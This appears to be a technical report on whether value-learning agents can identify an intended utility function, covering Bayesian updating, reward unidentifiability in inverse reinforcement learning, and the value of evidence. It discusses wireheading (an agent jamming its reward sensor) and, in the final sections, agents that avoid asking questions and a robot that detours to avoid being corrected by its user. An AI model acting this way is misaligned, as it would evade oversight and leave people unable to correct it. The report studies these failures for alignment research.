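# Whether a value-learning agent can identify the intended utility function from evidence it chooses to collect

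## What a value-learning agent is and what it can observe

A value-learning agent is an artificial agent that starts without a settled goal. Its designers give it a set of possible goals, a probability for each, and a rule for updating those probabilities as it acts and observes. When choosing actions, the agent considers all the possible goals and gives more weight to the likelier ones. AI safety researchers became interested in value learning because goals are hard to write down. A designer who wants a machine to make people happy has no formula for happiness, as Everitt and Hutter point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and even a good formula has to fit the machine's internal model of the world. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, compares value learning to how children learn values and notes that this approach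 leaves programmers some room to make corrections.

The designers hope the agent will come to believe in the goal they intend. Whether it does depends on the evidence it gets, which the agent strongly influences. It asks only some questions and never tries some actions. It makes these choices to do well according to its current beliefs, rather than to find out which goal is right.

### Utilities, histories and Bayes' rule

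A utility function assigns a number to each way that events could go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. In the general theory, each way that events could go is a history, which is the alternating sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) builds its model from a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations, and a belief that gives the probability of the next observation after any history and action. Because the utility function is applied to the whole history, it can depend on what the agent did as well as on what it saw. For example, a history in which the owner volunteers an answer can score higher than one in which the agent forges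 the same answer.

Much of the research on learning goals uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function and dynamics. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from the present state to each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the present one. The reward function assigns a number to arriving in each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state or, in the general theory, after each history. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so earlier rewards count for more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses these definitions. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who pursues it. The discounted rewards along a history add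 up to that history's utility, so an agent that is uncertain about the reward function is also uncertain about the utility function.

Now let U stand for one candidate utility function and P(U) for its prior probability, before the agent has seen anything. After a history h with actions a₁ … aₜ and observations o₁ … oₜ, Bayes' rule gives the utility posterior, the probability of each candidate given the history:

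P(U | h) = P(U) × P(o₁ … oₜ | a₁ … aₜ, U) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

The second factor is the product of the probabilities of the individual observations, each conditional on what came before it. The actions appear to the right of the conditioning bar because they are not themselves evidence. The agent chooses them knowing only the history, so it would have chosen the same ones whichever candidate was the intended one. However, they do determine which observations the agent can make.

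For two candidates, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it times the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two candidates. If the observation is equally probable under both, the odds don't change. Separating evidence is an observation whose probability differs between the candidates. If no course of action can produce separating evidence, the two candidates are observationally equivalent, and more data will not help to tell them apart.

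A rule can turn histories into probabilities over utilities without being Bayesian learning in this sense. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as any assignment of probabilities to reward functions given a complete history. It calls a narrower class of these processes uninfluenceable. In this class, the agent updates its beliefs about which environment it is in, and each environment has a fixed link to the reward functions. The agent can therefore learn about the right reward function but cannot change it by acting.

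### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put these pieces together and gave the value learner its name. He claimed that such an agent could learn and maximise any utility function, initially unknown to it, provided that the designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". After a history h, the agent takes the action a for which this sum is largest:

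Σ_H P(H | h, a) × ( Σ_U P(U | H) × U(H) )

Here H ranges over the complete histories that extend h to the end of the interaction. P(H | h, a) is the probability of H if the agent, having seen h, now takes action a. To calculate it, the agent has to predict its own later actions as well as the environment's responses. The inner sum is over the candidates U, and U(H) is the score that U assigns to H. P(U | H) is the utility posterior the agent would hold at the end of H, so it depends on everything in H, including observations the agent has not yet made when it chooses a.

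Armstrong writes the same rule with possible worlds instead of histories, and a world can contain facts that the agent never observes. He also says that the probability of a utility function being correct need not be 0 or 1 even given a complete description of the world, so such an agent could collect every relevant fact and still be unsure which utility function is correct.

A drone example from the post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why the posterior has to come from the end of the history. The drone must deliver a sandwich to a customer it thinks is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check which for a small penalty. Suppose that a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and the penalty is 0.1. If the drone delivers without checking, it expects 0.5. If it checks, there are two equally likely futures, and in each it knows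 the right place and delivers there, which is worth 0.9 after the penalty. Dewey's rule scores each future with the posterior at its end, so the drone checks. A drone that scored both futures with its present even odds would expect only 0.4 from checking, so it would not check.

The same post points out that the inner sum is a single number, V(H), for any complete history H. The designers fix the function V before the agent takes its first action, and it never changes. A value learner is therefore an ordinary maximiser of a single utility function over histories, and that function contains a learning rule. The designers don't have to write down the intended utility function, but they do have to specify P(U | H), which determines how each history counts as evidence about it.

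### How this differs from maximising a reward

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises a reward signal that it receives. Everitt and colleagues note that this is a special case of maximising a utility function over histories, in which each observation includes a reward and the utility of the history at each step is the latest reward. The agent therefore observes its utility directly. A value learner may see answers, human behaviour or even rewards, but these are only evidence about a utility function whose value it never observes.

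Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference between maximising reward and maximising utility with a chess player that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A capable enough reward maximiser would work out that a sensor stuck at 1 gives at least as much reward as good chess. Tampering with the sensor to get that reward is the "wireheading" in their paper's title. An agent with a utility function over board positions gains nothing by tampering, but somebody has to supply the function. Value learning tries to combine the advantages of both approaches. The agent learns the utility function, so nobody has to write it out, and a reading from a jammed sensor should count as very weak evidence about that function.

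A value learner can have a prior over utility functions, update it by Bayes' rule, and still have an incentive to jam its sensor. Everitt and Hutter also define a value learner that assumes the sensor always reports the true utility of the state. They prove that this agent assigns each action exactly the same value as the reward maximiser does. Once the agent has seen reward r in state s, its posterior keeps only the candidates that give s the utility r, so its average utility for s is r. It therefore has the same incentive to jam the sensor as the reward maximiser. The mistake is in the assumed link between utilities and observations, which leaves out the possibility of tampering.

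### AIXI with general utilities

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealised form of the reward maximiser, in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as an agent that treats every computable combination of dynamics and reward function as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more prior probability, and plans with the posterior. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

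*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that two histories which agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. It guarantees that an optimal policy exists; without it, there may be none. In the paper's example, an agent has one special action that gives utility 1 − 1/t if first taken at step t, with no discounting. The agent should take it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. The paper also covers hypotheses that stop making predictions partway through. One can read these as a chance that the agent dies, which requires assigning utilities to histories that end early, or as ignorance about what follows, which in the paper's treatment leads the agent to plan for the worst case.

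Wyeth and Hutter posted this version in December 2025, after an earlier one appeared in the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Their agent is given its utility function rather than learning it, but the result is still relevant to value learning because Dewey's rule reduces to the single function V. If V is continuous, as it always is when the interaction has a fixed last step, their framework should apply to it, after adding a constant if needed to keep V nonnegative. This settles whether there is a best way to pursue V, but not whether an agent that pursues V will ever believe in the intended utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says he does not expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down.

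### Two assumptions

Value learning can fail for reasons that have little to do with how the agent collects its evidence. Two assumptions rule out those reasons for the rest of this report.

One assumption is that the intended utility function has positive prior probability. Bayes' rule updates a candidate's probability by multiplying it, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Theorists can satisfy this assumption by making the set of candidates enormous, as AIXI does with its environments. A real system needs a smaller set, which may exclude the right candidate. Imprecise probability, which Wyeth and Hutter borrow from, models beliefs without this assumption.

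The other assumption is that the probabilities linking utilities to observations are correct. If a person's answers are right 80% of the time, the agent assumes that rate. An agent that assumed 95% would become confident too quickly, and two or three wrong answers could greatly shift its belief towards the wrong candidate. The value learner with the jammed sensor breaks this assumption too.

Both assumptions are generous. An agent that satisfies them has the intended utility function among its hypotheses and interprets its evidence as well as anyone could, but it can still fail to identify that function.

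### The papers example

An agent is clearing up its owner's office and comes across a pile of old papers. It can shred them or tidy them away. Either the papers are worthless to the owner or the owner values them, and the agent has one candidate utility function for each case:

| Final action | Utility if the papers are worthless | Utility if the owner values them |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 1 |
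| Shred | 3 | −10 |

The agent initially assigns probability 0.9 to "worthless" and 0.1 to "valued". Before it acts, it may ask the owner about the papers as often as it likes. Each question lowers utility by 0.2 under both candidates, since it takes up the owner's time. Each answer is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the agent knows this. The problem ends once the agent shreds or tidies. If it shreds, it gets no evidence afterwards of whether the owner minded.

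A complete history here is a sequence of questions and answers followed by one final action. If the agent asks two questions and then shreds, the "worthless" candidate scores the history at 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, and the "valued" candidate scores it at −10 − 0.4 = −10.4. The agent sees the same thing in either case, so it never observes the loss of ten. Problems with this structure are familiar in decision theory, and *Value of Information* (2026) uses the same one for agents that can question a person before taking a final action.

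Both standing assumptions hold in the example, since each candidate has positive probability and the owner does answer correctly at a rate of 0.8. Suppose the owner does value the papers. The owner's answers help distinguish the two candidates, because "I need those" has probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. Shredding and tidying give no evidence about which is correct. It remains to be determined whether the agent will ask enough questions to tell the candidates apart, given that each question carries a penalty and it is free to act at once, and whether any doubt left when it stops asking affects what it does with the papers.

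## Utilities that fit the same data but recommend different actions

An agent can collect a great deal of data about its owner without getting any closer to the intended utility function. To see why, take two candidates, U₁ and U₂, and divide the posterior of one by the posterior of the other. The sum over all candidates cancels, which leaves the prior odds times one likelihood ratio for each observation:

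P(U₁ | h) ÷ P(U₂ | h) = [P(U₁) ÷ P(U₂)] × [P(o₁ | a₁, U₁) ÷ P(o₁ | a₁, U₂)] × … × [P(oₜ | a₁o₁ … aₜ, U₁) ÷ P(oₜ | a₁o₁ … aₜ, U₂)]

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, so even a million observations that are equally probable under both candidates leave the odds where they were.

In a variant of the papers example where tidying doesn't end the interaction, the agent tidies the pile every evening, and every morning the owner approves with probability 0.9 and complains otherwise, whether or not the papers are worth anything. The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the papers are worthless. An approval multiplies these odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 and a complaint by 0.1 ÷ 0.1, so they are still 9 to 1 after a thousand approvals. If the agent had instead asked about the papers, the answer "I need those" would have cut the odds to 9 to 4, and a second such answer would have cut them to 9 to 16.

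After a thousand mornings, the agent predicts the owner's reactions as well as anyone could, so a designer who tested it on those predictions would find nothing wrong. But if the agent had to make a final choice now, it would expect a utility of 1.7 from shredding and 1 from tidying, the same as on the first day.

### Where the separating evidence is

How to fix this depends on which actions, if any, would produce separating evidence.

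Sometimes the agent's present actions already produce evidence that distinguishes the utilities. Suppose the owner approves of tidying with probability 0.9 if the papers are valuable but only 0.6 if they are worthless, since tidying rubbish is a waste of time. Each approval then multiplies the odds on "worthless" by 2/3, and each complaint multiplies them by 4. If the owner does value the papers, ten typical mornings bring nine approvals and one complaint, which lowers the odds on "worthless" from 9 to 1 to roughly even. Ten more make it about 10 to 1 that the owner values them. The agent doesn't need to seek this evidence, because it gets it by tidying.

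In the version with equal approval rates, the agent could separate the candidates only by asking the owner, who would answer, but it keeps tidying instead. Researchers call evidence about the actions an agent takes "on-policy" and evidence about the actions it doesn't take "off-policy". The owner's answer is off-policy evidence here. More on-policy data will not help, so the agent needs a reason to do something different.

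The agent also can't distinguish between some candidates, whatever it does. Suppose it knows the owner needs the papers, and it now has a scanner, so it can scan them and shred the originals. The owner may need only the contents, or may need the originals because they are signed deeds. If the only question the agent can ask is "Do you need these papers?", the answer has the same probabilities in both cases. Scanning and shredding the papers produces no reaction either, because the owner won't find out until long afterwards. The two candidates are therefore observationally equivalent, even though the agent should shred the originals under only one of them.

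This equivalence depends on what the agent can do and see. If the designers let it ask "Would a scan be enough?", it can tell the candidates apart. The agent can't give itself this ability by working harder, but a designer can add it in an afternoon, so it's useful to know which pairs of candidates such a change would separate.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, is where researchers have worked out these classes of candidates most precisely. Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As Amin and Singh state the result, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

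(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a, and P_π is the same table for the action the policy takes in each state. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, so it gives the total discounted reward from starting in each state and following the policy. Multiplying by P_a averages these totals over the states action a can lead to. The inequality therefore requires that the person cannot do better in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy.

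For example, suppose a person can walk between any two of three rooms, A, B and C, or stay put, and she always goes to A and stays there. The condition then reduces to two requirements, R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≥ R(C). With rewards listed in the order A, B, C, (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0, 0.9), (10, 9, 0) and (5, 5, 5) all satisfy both.

Ng and Russell call it "degeneracy" when many rewards fit the same observed policy. They suggest heuristics for choosing one, such as taking the reward under which that policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. A value learner has no separate step for choosing. If several rewards give the observed behaviour the same probability, it weighs them by its prior.

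Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every possible environment with those states. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, gives an equivalent reward, because the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total and the multiplication doesn't change how policies rank. They also prove the converse, that two rewards are equivalent only if they become identical once each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One of the two kinds of ambiguity, which they call representational unidentifiability, consists of scale, constants and the trivial reward, which is the same in every state and makes all behaviour optimal.

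The remaining problem is experimental unidentifiability, where the rewards differ but the observed environment does not reveal the difference. In the three rooms, (10, 9, 0) is (1, 0.9, 0) in different units, but (1, 0, 0.9) is a different reward. If room A is locked, the person goes to B under (1, 0.9, 0) and to C under (1, 0, 0.9). Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may also be rewarding, but less so, and lie on the way. With the walls in a different place, the agent's behavior shows that it values y too. Another arrangement shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Their algorithms choose environments to remove this kind of ambiguity.

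They describe representational unidentifiability as superficial "in some ways", which is fair if the aim is to explain one person's behaviour. It is a bigger problem for a value learner.

The agent averages the candidates' utilities, so a candidate in larger units has more influence on its decisions. In the papers example, doubling both numbers for the "valued" candidate gives tidying a score of 2 and shredding a score of −20. An owner with those utilities would behave the same way, because their choices don't depend on the units. But the agent now expects 0.7 from shredding (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20) and 1.1 from tidying (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2), so it tidies where before it would have shredded. The designers can't learn which units are right by observing optimal choices. They have to fix the candidates' relative scale when they write them down, and that scale stops mattering only once the posterior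 has concentrated on candidates that differ only in scale.

The trivial reward, on the other hand, is less of a problem for a Bayesian agent than for a method that lists consistent rewards. Amin and Singh stress that no behaviour rules it out, but a reward can be consistent with the data without making the data probable. If the agent assumes that a person with no preferences picks rooms at random, ten visits to A in a row have probability 1 in 59,049 under the trivial reward and probability 1 under (1, 0.9, 0), so the odds against the trivial reward would grow quickly. This result depends entirely on the assumption about how indifferent people choose, which the designers have to supply.

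### When ambiguity is harmless

An agent may not need to distinguish between candidate utility functions that fit the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether it does. The paper treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns everything the source would reveal about it, given unlimited data. If the source consists of demonstrations, f(R) is the policy of a person whose reward function is R. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the division of all possible reward functions into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. Reward functions in the same group are observationally equivalent for that source.

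The purpose for which somebody wants the reward is a function too. If the purpose is to find an optimal policy in some environment, g(R) is the set of policies that are optimal there under R. The source f is good enough for the purpose g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

The data can answer a question only if any two rewards they cannot distinguish give the same answer to it. This test also applies to intermediate steps in a calculation. If an object is too ambiguous for some purpose, anything that can be computed from it is too ambiguous as well.

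Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. They let the reward for a step depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Two kinds of change are especially important.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along any path, after discounting, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't affect, so its optimal policies stay the same. Researchers have known since 1999 that this holds in every environment.

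Redistribution over successor states (S′-redistribution in the paper) moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, one can add 2 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 2 from the reward for reaching the other. Redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible transitions arbitrarily. Unlike potential shaping, it depends on the dynamics, because the average reward depends on the transition probabilities.

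### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for two popular sources of data: demonstrations, in which a person acts, and trajectory comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. Many models of human choice assume Boltzmann noise, which means that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). People then usually choose the better option, but they make mistakes more often when the options are close in value and less often when β is larger. The table gives the main results.

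| Source, with unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that include every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Comparisons of short fragments, with Boltzmann noise | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
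| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes, for the states the agent can reach |
| Comparisons of short fragments, without mistakes | Scale and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except which rewards are zero and the order of the rest | Not always |

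Optimal demonstrations are consistent with a very large set of reward functions. For almost any choice of state values, there are rewards under which the observed actions attain those values and the other actions fall short. This ambiguity doesn't matter for planning in the same environment, because all these reward functions have the same optimal actions there. Noisy demonstrations leave a smaller set, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad the person thinks it is.

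Mistakes are even more useful in comparisons. Suppose a person compares a single transition with doing nothing, which is worth 0. With β = 1, if she prefers the transition 73% of the time, its reward must be about 1, because e ÷ (1 + e) is about 0.73. The same calculation recovers the reward of every possible transition. A person who never erred would reveal only the order of the rewards. For example, a gamble with equal chances of outcomes worth 3 and 1 has an average value of 2. It is better than a certain outcome worth 1.5 but worse than one worth 2.5, yet she would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. Skalse and colleagues find that asking her to rank gambles as well as outcomes removes this problem, leaving only scale, a form of potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined.

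These results depend heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Under the standing assumption that the agent reads its evidence correctly, the noise has that form and the data are unlimited. A real data set may be too small to estimate how often a person errs on each pair.

The "Yes" entries are encouraging for a value learner. If it learns from demonstrations and then acts in the environment where it observed them, its remaining uncertainty about the utility function usually doesn't affect the best plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for all three standard models of how people act, but adds that nobody can guarantee good results in a new environment.

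### When the dynamics change

Suppose a person chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1.5, and a risky action, which leads to state X or state Y with probability 0.5 each. Reward function R₁ assigns 1 to both states, while R₂, a redistribution of R₁, assigns 3 to X and −1 to Y.

| | R₁ pays (1, 1) | R₂ pays (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Risky action, probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
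| Risky action, probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 2.6 |

With even probabilities the risky action is worth 1 under both rewards, so both recommend the safe action. Boltzmann noise doesn't help separate them. With β = 1 the person takes the risky action by mistake about 38% of the time whichever reward she has, because a mistake loses the same amount of reward under both. However long an agent watches her, its odds between R₁ and R₂ stay at their prior value.

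If the probability of X rises to 0.9, the risky action is still worth 1 under R₁, but it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 under R₂. R₁ now recommends the safe action and R₂ recommends the risky one. The agent has to choose using the odds its designers gave R₁ and R₂, which the years of observation have not changed. It takes the safe action if the probability of R₁ is above 0.6875 and the risky action if it is below.

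Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go arbitrarily badly. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any choice of a number for each state and action where the dynamics differ, some redistribution of the true reward fits the old data perfectly and has the chosen numbers as its average rewards under the new dynamics. For each such state and action, the required averages under the old and new probabilities give two linear equations, which always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ. In the example, any reward that gives 1 + d in X and 1 − d in Y fits the old data, and the risky action's average reward under the new dynamics is 1 + 0.8d. Setting d to 123.75 raises that average to 100.

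This theorem applies to any source whose data one could compute from a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward of each action in each state. That includes all the standard kinds of demonstrations but not noisy comparisons of fragments, because these comparisons distinguish outcomes directly. If the person compares arriving in X with arriving in Y, then with β = 1 she picks X half the time under R₁ and 98% of the time under R₂. Such comparisons still do not determine the rewards of transitions that were impossible in the old environment, which would matter if the new one made them possible.

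Skalse and colleagues say that their result relies on letting rewards depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, and the Q-function determines the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate still keep the more general form because replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over next states, though always possible, gives an equivalent reward only for one set of dynamics.

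Restricting rewards to depend only on the current state also does not always help an agent learn from demonstrations. Suppose the rewards in the example come one step later, for being in X or Y, so that they meet this restriction. The person still chooses before she knows where she will end up, and the risky action still has the same average reward under both reward functions. If she has no choices to make in X or Y, her behaviour there is uninformative too. The agent could tell the two reward functions apart if it knew the Q-function in X, but it observes only her actions.

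An agent that learns from watching people usually faces different dynamics from theirs. A robot doesn't have the same strength, speed or access as the person it watched, so the same decision leads to different outcomes with different probabilities. Rewards that had always recommended the same actions often start to recommend different ones when the agent moves from the person's situation to its own.

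### How much the agent has to get right

The designers could aim for the agent to identify the optimal policy rather than the intended utility function. Requiring the exact function is too strict, because a mistake about units or potential shaping would count as a failure even if the agent then behaved perfectly.

michaelcohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, considered this second target in a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum. His post argues that an agent's caution depends on the information it expects to gain. In the comments he added that an agent would need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stopped learning much, and he suggested that this might reduce to being able to identify the optimal policy. Rohin Shah thought that too strong. If his household robot never worked out the optimal cleaning schedule but cleaned the house fairly regularly,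 that would be fine. He agreed that "conceptually" one would want something like Cohen's condition.

Shah's objection seems right, and it also applies to the test of Skalse and colleagues. A source fails that test if it can't distinguish two rewards that differ even slightly over which policy is best. The optimal policy can also be too weak a target. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms often don't find the optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. An agent that settles for its second-best plan needs to know whether that plan is nearly as good as the best one or disastrous, and two rewards with the same optimum can differ on this.

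A better target is a policy that is good enough whichever of the unseparated candidates is the intended one. To make this precise, let C be the set of candidates that the data leave unseparated from the intended utility function, including the intended one, and let V_U(π) be the expected utility of policy π according to candidate U. The worst loss of π over the unseparated class is

W(π) = the maximum over U in C of [ (the maximum over policies π′ of V_U(π′)) − V_U(π) ]

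For each candidate, the bracket gives how much the agent would lose by following π instead of the best policy for that candidate. W is the largest of these losses. If W is zero, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for π, and if W is small, Shah's robot passes.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) developed this measure for reward learning in general in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They object that the earlier test is hard to apply outside simple cases and only gives a yes or no. Their framework uses a loss function suited to the purpose, which for planning under new dynamics is the loss in the bracket above. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the purpose. If it is too large, no option is safe in the worst case, and one has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

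In the numerical example, Alice has unknown preferences over three objects on a road, and the goal is to estimate how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit give answers anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. The usual practice is to pick any reward that fits the data, which has a worst-case error of 1.64. This is a toy example with very little feedback, but it shows that the error can be bounded even when the data don't determine the exact answer.

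The bound depends on which rewards are in the candidate class. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the safe action has a worst loss of 0 under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics, with only R₁ and R₂ in the class, its worst loss is 1.1 and the risky action's is 0.5, so the risky action looks better. But the old data also fit every other reward that averages 1 over X and Y. If the class includes all such rewards with payments between −1 and 3, the risky action could be worth as little as −0.6. Its worst loss is then 2.1, while the safe action's is still 1.1, so the safe action looks better. Without any limit on the payments, both worst losses are infinite. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Some such limit is necessary, because otherwise a candidate could have a larger loss merely because it is expressed in larger units.

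Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because their learner has no probabilities over rewards. A value learner has such probabilities and maximises average utility under them, so it may not choose a plan with a small W. Someone judging such an agent should therefore calculate W for the plan the agent would follow. Within the unseparated class, the agent's probabilities keep their original proportions, so if the designers got those proportions wrong, no later evidence will correct them.

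In the scanner example, suppose tidying is worth 1 in either case, while scanning and then shredding is worth 2 if the owner needs only the contents and −10 if the owner needs the originals. Tidying has a worst loss of 1, and scanning and shredding has a worst loss of 11. An agent whose prior favours "contents" by 9 to 1 expects 0.8 from shredding, so it tidies. At 19 to 1 it expects 1.4, so it shreds. Both agents have seen the same evidence, and neither can find out whether it is right.

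## When the agent gains by avoiding or steering the evidence

An agent that could get separating evidence still has to choose to get it. An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to do so, because it never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

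A badly designed value learner can violate the theorem's assumptions. It may then actively avoid learning, or steer the evidence toward the answer that suits it.

### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

Suppose a value learner has to choose one final action a and can first make a free observation o, which tells it something about the intended utility function and nothing else. Write U(a) for the expected utility of a according to candidate U. If the agent decides now, it expects

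max over a of Σ_U P(U) × U(a)

If it observes first and then decides, it expects

Σ_o P(o) × [ max over a of Σ_U P(U | o) × U(a) ]

Let a* be the best action now. After any observation, the agent can still take a*, so the bracket is at least the value of a* under the new posterior. The second expression is therefore at least Σ_o P(o) Σ_U P(U | o) × U(a*). Summing P(o) × P(U | o) over all observations gives the prior P(U), so this lower bound equals the value the agent expects if it decides now. The gain is positive if some possible observation would make another action better than a*.

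In the papers example, suppose the agent can ask the owner one question without losing any utility. If it doesn't ask, it expects 1.7 from shredding. If it asks, the owner says "I need those" with probability 0.26. The probability that the papers are worthless then falls to 9/13 and the expected utility of shredding falls to −1, so the agent tidies instead and gets 1. With probability 0.74, the owner says the papers can go. The probability that they are worthless then rises to 36/37, and the agent shreds them for an expected utility of about 2.65. The average over the two answers is 2.22, so asking raises the agent's expected utility by 0.52.

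Good's proof assumes that the observation is free and that making it doesn't change what the available actions lead to. The second assumption fails if, for example, someone offers you a bet on a hidden coin but withdraws it when they see you peek. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the guarantee fails in games because opponents respond to what a player knows. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

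The result also requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action according to its new beliefs. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes these requirements somewhat by extending the result to agents who are uncertain about what they have observed. But according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

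Two steps of the proof matter most for a value learner. First, the agent scores each possible future with the posterior it would hold in that future. Second, those posteriors average to its present probabilities. Dewey's rule specifies the scoring, but whether the averaging holds depends on the P(U | H) the designers specify.

### Scoring the future with present utilities

Stuart Armstrong's cake-or-death problem shows what happens when the scoring is wrong. In the post *Cake, or death!*, an agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. One assigns 1 to each cake the agent gives someone, and the other assigns 1 to each death. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths. It can first ask its programmer which is better. Asking would not reduce what it can produce, and the answer would settle which utility function is correct.

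If the programmer says "cake", the agent makes a cake, which it then values at 1. If the programmer says "death", it produces three deaths, which it then values at 3. Each answer has probability 0.5, so asking has an expected value of 2. Without asking, the best plan is three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent should ask.

An early formula for value learning led to the opposite choice, because it scored every future with the agent's present probabilities. By those probabilities, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, whatever the programmer later says. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it is worth (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1. Without asking, the agent would choose the three deaths, worth 1.5. It doesn't ask, because the programmer might say "cake" and the agent would then make one, which scores lower.

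This mistake makes a free question look harmful, whereas in the sandwich example it only made checking look pointless to the drone. With this scoring, evidence about utilities can never look worth having, because the agent's present mixture of utilities rates whatever it does after the observation no higher than the best action available now. This reverses Good's inequality. In the papers example, an agent that scored the future this way would expect 0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 1.7, or about 1.52, from asking the free question and 1.7 from shredding the papers without asking, so it would shred them.

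Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a robot that has to deliver an item from a shop. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting the item at home and 0.4 to the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and to the wrong place 0. The robot runs a simple algorithm based on inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and then takes the action that maximises that function. So the robot sets off for the user's home.

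One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If she sees the robot heading the wrong way, she will tell it, and the robot will understand. But the robot currently maximises the "home" reward. Getting home without being redirected earns a reward of 1, while passing the restaurant has an expected reward of only 0.6, since there is a 0.4 chance that the user redirects the robot to the office. It would therefore accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid her.

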